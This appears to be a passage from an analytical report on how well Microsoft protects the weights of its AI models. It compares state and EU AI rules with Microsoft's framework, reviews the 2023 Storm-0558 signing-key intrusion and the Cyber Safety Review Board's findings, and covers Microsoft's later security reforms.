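The law makes a developer's own promises enforceable but does not prescribe any particular control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. That amount is trivial to Microsoft, though a public lawsuit might matter. The law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because specific promises are easier to break.

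California's rule on reporting incidents is weak. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a frontier model and used it for a year without causing either, this rule would not require the developer to tell the state.

California's law probably doesn't bind Microsoft yet. MAI-Base-2's pre-training probably used no more than half of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law also counts reinforcement learning, but for the total to pass the threshold, that stage would have to use at least as much computing as pre-training did, and perhaps more than twice as much. Microsoft could also come under the law by retraining another company's larger model, because the count may then include the original training, or by training a bigger model that it hasn't announced. If none of these has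 happened, California cannot penalise Microsoft for breaking the framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds, so the doubt about Microsoft's models applies in New York too. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The biggest difference may be that New York's financial regulator gets broad power to make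 rules under the act, and it might eventually require more detail about weights than either law does now.

### Requirement by requirement

The table compares some of the more concrete requirements with Microsoft's public statements. "Cannot tell" means that the statements cited so far do not show whether Microsoft has the required control, though it may well have it.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Microsoft's words | Result |
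|---|---|---|---|
| Specify which attackers the security should stop | EU code | "Most cybercrime groups and insider threats", for high-scoring models | Partly met: no target for baseline or critical models |
| Encrypt weights to 256-bit strength | EU code; RAND, SL2 | "Model weights are encrypted" | Partly met: no strength given |
| Keep a register of every stored copy | EU code | None | Cannot tell |
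| Review access at least every six months | EU code | "Access control list hygiene" | Partly met: no interval given |
| Limit how many people can reach the weights directly | EU code; RAND, SL3 | Only core research, safety and security teams, for the most capable models | Partly met: no number given |
| Give nobody permanent access | RAND, SL3 | Just-in-time access, but only in answers to the OECD | Partly met |
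| Have several people approve each full copy | RAND, SL3 | None | Cannot tell |
| Run background checks on people who could reach the weights | EU code | None | Cannot tell |
| Describe protection against tampering and theft | California | Access controls, encryption, and red teams that try to steal weights | Partly met: little on tampering |
| Describe how the company manages risks from internal use | California | Tests during training; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough | Partly met: no rules for internal use |
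| Review the framework yearly and publish major changes within 30 days, with reasons | California | Promises both, and gives reasons in a change log | Met |

Microsoft's statements are strongest on procedure, and they match the law least on internal use. California treats extensive internal use of a model as a decision that needs its own review, but Microsoft promises a formal review only before deployment. Microsoft's lawyers could argue that its early testing and its promise to pause already cover internal use, since both apply before release. Still, if Microsoft trains a model above California's threshold, it will probably have to add a provision on internal use.

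### Checks by outsiders

A company can keep its controls secret from the public and still let some outsiders examine them. RAND describes a thorough examination at SL3, in which the company hires an elite outside team, pays it enough to attempt complicated attacks, and shows it the system's design and code. The team can also request any further access that would help it test other parts of the system. Such a team is more likely to notice careless access than people who only read the company's policies. Some developers already let organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test their models, but those tests mostly concern how the models behave, so they do not prove that the weights are secure.

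The outside evaluators Microsoft describes in the framework would see much less than RAND's red team. They may query a model through an interface like the one customers use or review tests Microsoft has already run. Microsoft employees who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside evaluators. The evaluators' job is to measure what the model can do, and Microsoft does not promise to show them who can access the weights.

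The EU code may not force Microsoft to go further, because it calls for independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. Microsoft could reasonably say that its expertise is adequate, since RAND names the Microsoft Security Response Center as a place where good red-team members gain experience. RAND is stricter than the code and wants an accredited outside organisation to test the system from SL2 upwards, however skilled the company's staff are.

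Companies have good reason to keep the published text short. RAND accepts that they hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Its measures for SL3 include decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, and a decoy stops working once thieves know where it is. Even naming a level could do harm. If Microsoft announced that it had reached SL2, competent intelligence services would know they could steal the weights. California's law lets developers redact details to protect their cybersecurity, provided that they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

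But RAND also warns against leaving these decisions entirely to a company's security team when a mistake could harm people outside the company. It wants policymakers to understand how a developer's measures translate into actual security. That requires Microsoft to give the details to somebody, though not necessarily the public. The AI Office should receive them if Microsoft releases MAI-Base-2 in Europe and the exemption for weaker models does not apply.

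## How the Storm-0558 intrusion worked

Microsoft, the US government and independent researchers all published accounts of the 2023 intrusion, so outsiders know more than they usually do about how Microsoft protects its most valuable secrets. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board gathered information from 20 organisations, including victims and rival cloud companies, but it relied mostly on Microsoft's account of events inside Microsoft's network.

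Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. The stolen key still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had not retired it on time, and it opened government mail because Microsoft's mail software did not check tokens properly.

### An old key that still worked

Microsoft runs two identity systems. One, which it designed more than 20 years ago, handles consumer accounts such as those on Outlook.com. The other, Entra (formerly Azure Active Directory), handles accounts for companies and government departments. Each has its own signing keys. Microsoft (2023) said in its first public notice about the intrusion, on 11 July 2023, that each kind of key should work only in its own system.

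Companies regularly replace ("rotate") their signing keys so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise keys and planned to do the same for its consumer keys, but staff still rotated those by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. The pause lasted until the intrusion, though a short one may have been sensible. Microsoft also had no automatic alert to tell engineers when a key in use was getting old.

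Microsoft was due to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It told the Board that it delayed removing the key because strengthening the consumer key systems was unexpectedly difficult. By 2023 Microsoft no longer intended to sign new tokens with the key, but its services still accepted tokens that someone else had signed with it.

Outsiders can confirm part of this account. Microsoft publishes a list of the public keys that correspond to its secret ones, so that services can check the signatures on the tokens they receive. Wiz, a cloud security company, compared archived copies of that list in *Compromised Microsoft Key*. It found a key whose digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. That key had been listed since at least 2016, with a certificate that ran from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. It was still on the list on 27 June 2023, more than two years after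 the certificate expired, and Microsoft had replaced it by 5 July.

### Why a consumer key opened government mail

A signing key has a private half and a public half. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the identity system signs each token with the private half, and the receiving service checks the signature with the public half. The 2016 key used a common method called RSA. In simplified form, the signer calculates a number h from the token's contents and computes the signature s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiving service then checks that s^e mod n = h. The numbers n and e can be public, but only the key's owner should know d.

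If someone alters one letter of a signed token, h changes and the check fails. But a thief who has d can sign any token without contacting Microsoft. A correct signature proves which key made it, but not whether Microsoft intended that key for consumers or for government departments, so the receiving service has to check that separately.

This extra check became essential in September 2018, when Microsoft introduced a shared endpoint, a web address that listed both consumer and enterprise keys for applications serving both kinds of customer. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company updated its documentation to explain which keys to accept for which accounts, but it did not add the check to the software library that developers used to verify signatures. When Microsoft's mail developers switched to the shared endpoint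 in 2022, they wrongly assumed that the library performed every necessary check.

Suppose Storm-0558 wanted to read the mail of a US diplomat. It would write a token containing the diplomat's identity, the ID number of the 2016 key, and an "issuer", which identifies the customer directory the token supposedly comes from. In this case the issuer would be the State Department's directory. The group would then sign the token with the stolen key and send it to the mail service. Leaving aside routine checks such as the expiry time, the mail service should have done the following:

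1. Find the key's ID number on the published list. The 2016 key was there.
2. Check the signature against the public key. It was correct, because the group had the real private key.
3. Compare the issuer in the token with the issuer listed beside the key. The token had the State Department's directory, while the list had Microsoft's consumer directory. Since they did not match, the service should have rejected the token.

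The mail service did the first two and skipped the third, so it treated the forged token as a government employee's pass.

Microsoft tells outside developers that a service should validate a token before accepting it as proof of authorisation. Its own mail developers mistakenly thought they were doing this. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* reasonably argues that if Microsoft's developers misunderstood the company's documentation, some of its customers probably did too.

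It is unclear how Storm-0558 discovered the missing check. Microsoft suggested to the Board that the group may have found it by trial and error. Wiz theorized that the group could have read the library's public code, noticed that it did not compare issuers, and guessed that some developers would forget to do it themselves.

### From a forged token to 60,000 emails

The group used the forged tokens to get into Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service. There it could get Microsoft's own software to issue a second token for retrieving messages from Exchange Online. Another design flaw let the group use an old token of this kind to get a new one without starting again.

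In a technical analysis published on 14 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) described the group's scripts for downloading messages, attachments and whole conversations. The group sent its requests through proxy servers, which hid where they came from. It mostly worked from eight to five, Monday to Friday, Chinese time.

Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department first identified six compromised accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, and later found seven more.

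According to the Board, the group could have used the key and the missing check to get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. But Microsoft believes the group chose its targets carefully to lower the risk of detection.

Wiz found that someone with the key could also have forged tokens for personal accounts in SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, and in other companies' applications that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Applications that omitted the issuer check could have exposed organisations' accounts as well. Microsoft says it saw forged tokens only in its mail services. Customers would have trouble checking their own applications for forged tokens, because most do not record which key signed a token.

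Microsoft gives 15 May 2023 as the date of the first known access, about a month before anyone noticed the intrusion. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because standard logs went back only 30 days. The group began using a new set of servers for its tokens around 15 May, which gives Microsoft's date some support. But some of the proxy addresses that Microsoft linked to the campaign had been active since March.

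### How the State Department noticed

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail. The next day a rule the team had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts.

The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to Exchange Online mailboxes. State had worked out which applications normally opened its mailboxes and how they behaved, so that the rule could flag anything different. The alerts could have been false alarms, which the rule had raised before, but State's analysts looked into them and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday before a holiday weekend.

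State could see this log only because it had bought a premium licence. Few of the other victims, if any, had one. Few organisations that had the log studied it closely, because it contained so much data. State had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to its mailboxes, and many smaller organisations could not have done the same analysis.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA later simulated the email theft. It did not have the stolen key, so it used tokens it had generated legitimately. It concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Other victims could therefore in principle have found the intrusion, but most did not have that log.

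The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence either. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the intrusion, but could not recover records it had never collected. Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs Microsoft provided later showed that the group first got in on 6 June.

### Ten days on the wrong track

Microsoft initially assumed that Storm-0558 was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. Because of Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, and found nothing useful.

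Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the group's access did not match any tokens in the enterprise identity system's logs. They considered whether someone had stolen an enterprise signing key. On 26 June they found that the key was a consumer one, which should not have worked for enterprise mail. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any enterprise token signed that way had to be forged, which helped the analysts trace the rest of the intrusion.

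The dates in the official account conflict. According to the Board, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, two days before it discovered that anyone was misusing it. The Board cites Microsoft's technical analysis for this, but there Microsoft says it stopped the group from renewing its tokens on 26 June, blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from Outlook Web Access on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the key for affected consumer accounts on 3 July.

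Microsoft's dates seem more likely to be correct. They put the discovery before the response, and they fit Wiz's finding that the old key was still on the archived list on 27 June. The Board may have made a mistake, or 24 June may refer to an earlier step that Microsoft did not describe. If Microsoft is right, the stolen key could still open enterprise mail for up to 11 days after the State Department reported the intrusion.

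### The engineer's account in 2021

Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft traced that intrusion to an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company it had bought in April 2020. It believes that, before the purchase, the group compromised the engineer's device because of the engineer's expertise in 5G and advanced networking.

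After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without discovering that the device was compromised. The group captured a genuine authentication token and reused it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's network, which did not require a signing key. The group then went through documents in SharePoint. Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about how the company managed Azure and its identity systems.

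Microsoft's leading theory is that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key. When a program crashes, the computer may save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to debug. Microsoft reported that its consumer signing system crashed in April 2021. The resulting dump might have contained the key, and someone might have moved the file from the isolated signing environment to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 could then have used the engineer's account to take the file.

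This explanation is partly plausible, since Microsoft says the engineer's account had access to the debugging environment and that its rules at the time did not forbid moving crash dumps there. But Microsoft has never found a crash dump containing the key, as it acknowledged in March 2024 when it corrected its earlier public explanation. It still thinks that operational errors probably exposed the key and that Storm-0558 obtained it through the engineer's account. In an entry on the incident, Wiz says only that the debugging server "may have contained" a crash dump from the signing system.

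The other evidence for a link is circumstantial. The same group carried out both intrusions, and it was interested in identity systems in 2021. Microsoft also told the Board that it knew of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. That is weak evidence, because Microsoft had already let a device connect without noticing it was compromised, and it may have missed other intrusions.

The theory also implies a gap of about two years between the suspected theft and the first known use of the key. Part of the delay may be because the mail service did not start using the shared endpoint until 2022. Before then, the key would have given access to consumer accounts, and perhaps to accounts in other applications that lacked the issuer check. The group might also have used it without anyone noticing.

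### Forty-six hypotheses and too few logs

Once Microsoft realised that someone had a signing key, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how the theft could have happened, including that the group had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption and that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. The teams Microsoft assigned to the hypotheses were still working nine months later. Microsoft had asked them to prove how the theft occurred, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

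Microsoft's insider threat investigation found no evidence that a malicious employee took part in the 2023 intrusion, and the company considers an insider unlikely. It may well be right, since Storm-0558 has a long record of attacking from outside. Investigators have linked the group to a 2011 intrusion at the security company RSA, in which the attackers stole secret keys for generating login codes.

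Microsoft's failure to find evidence of an insider is weak evidence that none was involved, because the company did not have the logs or other forensic data to show how or when the key left. Microsoft attributes the missing logs for the suspected 2021 theft to its log retention policies. If someone copied the key when it was created in 2016, that was seven years before anyone began looking. The finding about insiders also comes from Microsoft's own investigation, and the Board does not describe any independent check of it.

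The missing logs also make the extent of the damage uncertain. Wiz pointed out that if Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, it could have been forging tokens for other services for two years. Wiz also asked whether Microsoft's logs went back far enough to rule this out.

It is also uncertain whether the group took only one key. After Microsoft blocked the stolen key, Storm-0558 tried unsuccessfully to make new tokens and turned to phishing. Microsoft reasonably took this as a sign that the group could no longer use any signing key, but it doesn't show that the group had stolen only one. Microsoft had replaced all the consumer keys that were valid at the time, so any others the group had stolen would also have stopped working. Microsoft says it has no indication that the group used another key, while the Board considered the question unresolved.

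There appears to be no later finding about how the key left Microsoft. In August 2024, Microsoft added a note to its technical analysis saying that it now calls the group Antique Typhoon, but the same page still describes how the group got the key as "a matter of ongoing investigation".

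## What the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The Board did not know how the signing key had left the company, but it knew a good deal about the decisions that had made the key so useful to a thief, and it based its conclusions on that evidence.

### How the Board worked

According to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025), the Board was a federal advisory body loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board could recommend changes but not order them.

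The Secretary of Homeland Security announced the review on 11 August 2023, and the Board dated its report 20 March 2024. Twelve members took part, eight of them federal officials and the other four from a bank, a telecoms company, a policy group and a security nonprofit. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers from November 2023, and the Board thanked it for its "full cooperation".

The Board also asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their own identity systems, so it could compare Microsoft with its rivals. Google records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid, because it isn't in the database. Amazon gives each customer's users separate keys, and each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. Under Amazon's or Oracle's arrangement, one stolen key should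 not give access to the mail of 22 organisations, as it did at Microsoft.

Google had rebuilt its system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies by attackers whom investigators later linked to Storm-0558. Microsoft had the same warning, and the Board found that the other major providers had acted on it.

This comparison is weaker because the rivals described their own systems and the Board does not report testing them. But Amazon's customers have to follow its signing method in their own software, so a false description of that method would have been easy to catch.

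### Seven grounds for the verdict

Four of the Board's seven grounds concern technical controls. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors, failed to notice the theft of its key, lacked protections that other providers had, and let a compromised laptop from a company it had recently bought onto its network.

The Board concluded that Microsoft could have made the 2016 key useless by 2023 if it had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for old keys. It also found that a proper check on consumer keys would have kept the thief out of government mail, and that an alarm for tokens built differently from those made by Microsoft's own software might have exposed the forgeries without a customer's help.

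The Board gave two more grounds, both concerning governance. Microsoft was slow to correct a false public statement about the intrusion, and in January 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for a different government had got into its corporate email. The Board had not investigated the second intrusion, but took it as a sign that Microsoft still was not giving security enough priority.

The remaining ground is Microsoft's importance rather than a failing. More than a billion people and organisations depend on its products, so the Board expected the highest standards from it. The Board might not have used the word "inadequate" for the same mistakes at a small company. But Google and Amazon are also enormous, and according to the Board, Microsoft had fallen behind them.

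The Board conceded that any one of these failings might be understandable, and reached its verdict about Microsoft's culture by considering them all together. The pause in replacing keys is probably the best evidence for that verdict. It lasted from 2021 until the intrusion, so managers had plenty of time to reconsider, whereas programmers at any company might forget a check.

### The explanation Microsoft left uncorrected

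The late correction bears most directly on whether to believe what Microsoft publishes about its own security.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. Microsoft presented most of the crash-dump theory as fact, including that a software flaw had let the key into the dump. It admitted that it had no logs of the theft itself and called its explanation the "most probable mechanism". TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* quotes Microsoft as saying it had corrected both the flaw and the failure to detect the key in the dump. A customer could reasonably conclude that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem.

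Many outsiders accepted the post's account. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the worlds largest companies* quoted a former NSA employee who said the post had "reset the bar" for transparency. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft had finished its investigation and discovered how the group began its campaign. Wiz also praised the company's openness, but thought the post raised as many questions as it answered.

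Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it was inaccurate, because the company had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft told the Board this in November 2023 and said it had not decided when to publish an update. Early in the review, it had told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board pressed for an answer in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege, and that it would consider an update once the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the "near future". It published the correction on 12 March, more than six months after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

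In its defence, Microsoft wrote in the correction that the new information did not change its guidance to customers. An administrator using the old version to decide which settings to change would have received the same guidance.

But customers also had to decide whether to keep sensitive mail with Microsoft at all, and the error mattered a great deal for that decision. As the Board argued, losing a key by unknown means is much worse than losing it by known ones, because the company cannot tell whether attackers can still use the same method.

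Microsoft published a detailed, widely praised post about its own security, learned that it was wrong, and left it uncorrected for months. None of this shows that Microsoft meant to deceive anyone. It may well have believed the post when it published it, and it acknowledged the mistake to the Board. But the episode should worry readers of the Frontier Governance Framework. Outsiders had no way to discover the error, and they have no way now to check who can open the weights of Microsoft's models.

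Microsoft's use of the word "material" is also a concern because California's AI law penalises false statements about following a framework only if they are materially false or misleading. If Microsoft judged an error in its statements about model weights the way it judged this one, it might see no need to correct it.

### Recommendations about access

The Board made 25 recommendations. Microsoft says 16 of them apply to it, including four addressed to Microsoft alone and 12 addressed to all cloud providers. Several of the recommendations concern who can access a company's most valuable secrets and how to detect misuse.

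The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to take direct charge of the company's security culture. It said they should publish a plan with specific timelines and hold leaders at every level accountable for it. Public dates let outsiders see when a company misses a deadline. The Board also said Microsoft should consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements, so that feature work would not compete with security for resources.

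The Board asked providers to log all access to their identity systems and the private keys inside them, and to analyse these logs continuously for misuse by insiders as well as outsiders. It said they should keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and perhaps for ten years or more in the most valuable cases.

How long Microsoft would have had to keep its records on the 2016 key depends on the definition of "in use". The key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021. If use ended then, Microsoft could have deleted the records in April 2023, about ten weeks before the State Department noticed the intrusion. But Microsoft's services accepted the key until late June 2023. If that counts as use, Microsoft would have had to keep the records until mid-2025, and its investigators could have looked up who had accessed the key in 2021. Even then, they might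 have missed a copy that left the signing system in a crash dump, unless Microsoft had also recorded files leaving that system.

The Board also recommended storing keys in isolated systems, ideally in hardware security modules, which sign tokens internally so the key never has to leave the device. An intruder who took over an engineer's account might be able to misuse the device for a while but could not extract the key. The Board accepted that these devices may not be practical at the largest scales. In those cases, it wanted providers to keep keys isolated and release them as rarely as possible.

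The board also recommended that cloud providers give customers at least six months of logs at no extra charge, showing all access to their business data, including access by the provider. The logs would help customers catch a provider's employees looking at data they shouldn't.

Finally, the Board wanted CISA to check every year which of these practices the major providers to the US government had adopted, and to publish the results. If a company refused to answer, CISA should say so. This recommendation would help outsiders most, because they would no longer depend on a company's own progress reports. The Board used the word "validate", which suggests more than a questionnaire, but did not explain how CISA should confirm the answers.

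### Microsoft's reply

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered the House Committee on Homeland Security's questions about the report under oath on 13 June 2024. He said Microsoft accepted responsibility for every finding and would carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to it (transcript published as *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025).

When asked, Smith said Microsoft would publish deadlines. He added that the company would have to work out with CISA how much detail to release, since people in Moscow could read anything that Americans could. Microsoft had invited CISA to its headquarters to go through the whole plan. This is a sensible compromise, although the public will see only what Microsoft and CISA choose to release.

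Smith also announced that one-third of the individual part of top executives' annual bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. He guessed that the individual part was 15 or 20% of their cash pay. If so, about 5 to 7% of their cash pay would depend on security, and a smaller share of their total pay once stock is included.

Smith was less accepting when members of Congress asked about particular findings. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism. The Board had concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from a 2002 instruction by Bill Gates, its co-founder, to choose security over new features. Smith denied this when asked. He thought the real mistake was that, as Microsoft hired more security experts, other employees came to rely on them to do the whole job.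 His explanation may be better, but it differs from the Board's, which he had said Microsoft accepted.

Smith also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a customer discovering the intrusion was "the way it should work," because nobody can see everything and the State Department was watching its own mail. He was partly right, but Microsoft was in a much better position than any customer to notice that someone was signing tokens with a key the company had meant to retire.

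When asked about the uncorrected post, he first said the theory about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone useful information. Later he conceded, "We should've updated it again." He counted four earlier updates, though the Board mentions only one correction to the September post.

### How far to trust the verdict

The Board's findings are stronger evidence than anything Microsoft has published about itself, because outsiders chose the questions and could press for answers. But the Board could not compel answers. Congress had not established it in law, so it relied on what companies were willing to share. The Board believed Microsoft had answered as well as it could, but it could not override the claim of attorney-client privilege. Smith warned the House Committee on Homeland Security that the next company might be less willing to share everything.

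Readers cannot check all of the Board's sources either. About a quarter of the 179 footnotes in the Board's report contain only the word "Anonymized", including one for the statement that Storm-0558 may have reached other keys. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an intelligence agency, a rival or a victim raised that possibility.

The Board's conclusion about Microsoft's culture goes further than its published evidence. The Board wrote that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment, but it gave no figures for the company's spending and cited no staff surveys. It inferred the culture mainly from decisions connected with one intrusion. Inquiries into disasters nearly always find bad decisions, and a similar inquiry into Google or Amazon might have found some too.

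The verdict has some outside support. On the morning of the hearing, ProPublica reported that a former employee said they had warned Microsoft about a flaw that Russian hackers later exploited. Smith said he had not yet read the article. Joyce (2024), a Board member, stood by the conclusion in *Cyber Safety Review Board* but credited Microsoft with significant effort since then to replace outdated technology.

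Conflicts of interest probably did not affect the main findings much. Smith complained to the committee that the Board included employees of Microsoft's competitors. A member of Congress replied that those employees had taken no part in the findings or recommendations, and none of the 12 members listed as taking part came from Google, Amazon or Oracle. The government's own role is more of a problem, because the NSA, the FBI and CISA each had an official on the Board and also gave it evidence. Those officials may have been reluctant to criticise their own agencies, which would make the report less reliable on the government's response than on Microsoft's errors.

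### After January 2025

The Board never returned to Microsoft to see what had changed. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including those on the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The department's AI safety board also lost its members, Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Chinese hacking at the time, and its seats were still empty in November 2026, according to Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026).

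That month Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day. Officials have not linked the failure to hackers, but the only detailed explanation is Microsoft's own post-mortem. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) thought such accounts might be accurate but wished an independent body could examine them.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements for the board. Senator Ed Markey wants a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If someone stole the weights of an American company's model before such a board existed, the public would probably have to rely on the company's account of how it happened.

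## What Microsoft reports about its Secure Future Initiative

With the Board gone, the fullest public account of Microsoft's repairs comes from Microsoft itself. The company published progress reports on the Secure Future Initiative in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. *Operationalizing security*, a Microsoft article about the November 2025 report, says the company's figures go through "serious validation and verification" before publication. This seems to mean checks by Microsoft's own staff, since the section heading refers to internal verification and the text below it doesn't mention an outside auditor.

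The figures are still worth reviewing because several concern the weaknesses that Storm-0558 exploited, and outsiders can compare the published figures with later ones or with an investigator's findings.

### From a staff email to 28 objectives

Microsoft announced the initiative in November 2023, five months before the Board's report came out. SecurityWeek noted at the time that the Board was already investigating the intrusion. Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, and two other executives wrote the announcement as an email to staff, which the company also published. They promised to make software development safer, strengthen identity systems, and halve the time Microsoft took to fix security flaws in its cloud.

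Microsoft's identity promises covered both main technical failures behind the intrusion. Microsoft would move its signing keys into specialised hardware and replace them automatically, with "no potential for human access". It would also require its developers to use standard identity libraries, which would perform checks that a team might otherwise forget. Microsoft had worked out much of the remedy before the Board recommended it, though only after a customer had discovered the intrusion.

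In May 2024, a month after the Board's report became public, Microsoft expanded the initiative. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set out three principles: consider security first when designing a product, switch protections on by default, and keep improving them once the product is running. It also divided the work into six "pillars" containing 28 objectives. Several objectives concern "tenants", which are separate areas of Microsoft's cloud, each with its own users and settings.

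| Pillar | Objectives | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | 7 | Keep signing keys in hardware and replace them quickly and automatically |
| Tenants and production systems | 6 | Admit only secure, managed devices |
| Networks | 3 | Divide production networks into isolated segments |
| Engineering systems | 5 | Give people no more access to source code than they need |
| Detecting threats | 4 | Keep all security logs for at least two years |
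| Response | 3 | Fix serious cloud flaws faster |

Eighteen of the 28 objectives include the figure 100%, as in "100% of user accounts" or "100% of security logs". Four months later, Microsoft admitted in its *September 2024 progress report* that in many cases it would never reach 100%, because the amount of work changes as new systems appear. The admission is sensible, but it leaves unclear what Microsoft means when it later says an objective has reached its "target state".

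Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for one part of the company or one kind of risk. By September 2024 they covered 13 areas, including identity, Azure and AI. One deputy covered core systems and mergers and acquisitions, which matters because Storm-0558 first got onto the corporate network through an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Senior executives review progress every week, and the board gets an update every quarter. Part of the executives' pay depends on security, as Smith later told Congress, and every employee's performance review now covers it.

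Microsoft says the initiative has used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. The company has more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so this is a very large commitment, though the figure measures effort and is only weak evidence of results.

Microsoft has published few deadlines for the initiative. The Board had asked for a public plan with specific timelines, and Smith told Congress that Microsoft would publish dates. Neither the May announcement nor the September report gives a completion date for any of the 28 objectives. Microsoft may have given dates to CISA privately, but without published dates the public can't tell whether an unfinished objective is late.

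### Signing keys and tokens

Microsoft reports its most complete progress on signing keys. In an early update on the initiative, Microsoft said it aimed to fully automate key management by the end of that year, and it apparently did. By September 2024, it was generating, storing and replacing the keys for its consumer and enterprise identity systems inside hardware security modules, without anyone handling them. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* linked this to the Board's concern that Microsoft had never automated the replacement of its consumer keys.

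The new hardware had also generated all the keys then in use. If Microsoft had moved its old keys into the modules instead, anyone who had already copied one could have kept using it. The claim covers Microsoft's public and US government clouds, and the company does not say how often it replaces a key.

An intruder who controls the signing service might still get the hardware to sign a forged token, so Microsoft has been moving the signing services to "confidential" virtual machines, whose memory stays encrypted while they run. Microsoft reported in *Securing our future* (2025), its summary of the April 2025 report, that it had finished the move for the consumer service and started on Entra, the enterprise one. By November, it had moved about 95% of Entra's signing machines, leaving about 5% without this protection.

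Microsoft says these changes address the methods it "suspects" Storm-0558 used, though it still doesn't know how the group got the key. The new hardware would probably help even if the group used another method, since it protects against most ways of copying a key. Microsoft also restricted access to crash dumps from its production systems, which addresses its leading theory of how the group did it.

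In September 2024 Microsoft said it had set up alerts that page someone whenever anyone interacts with the signing key systems. Of the measures Microsoft reports, this would do the most against a dishonest employee, because it could catch an insider who has the proper permissions, provided that the person paged isn't the one misusing the keys.

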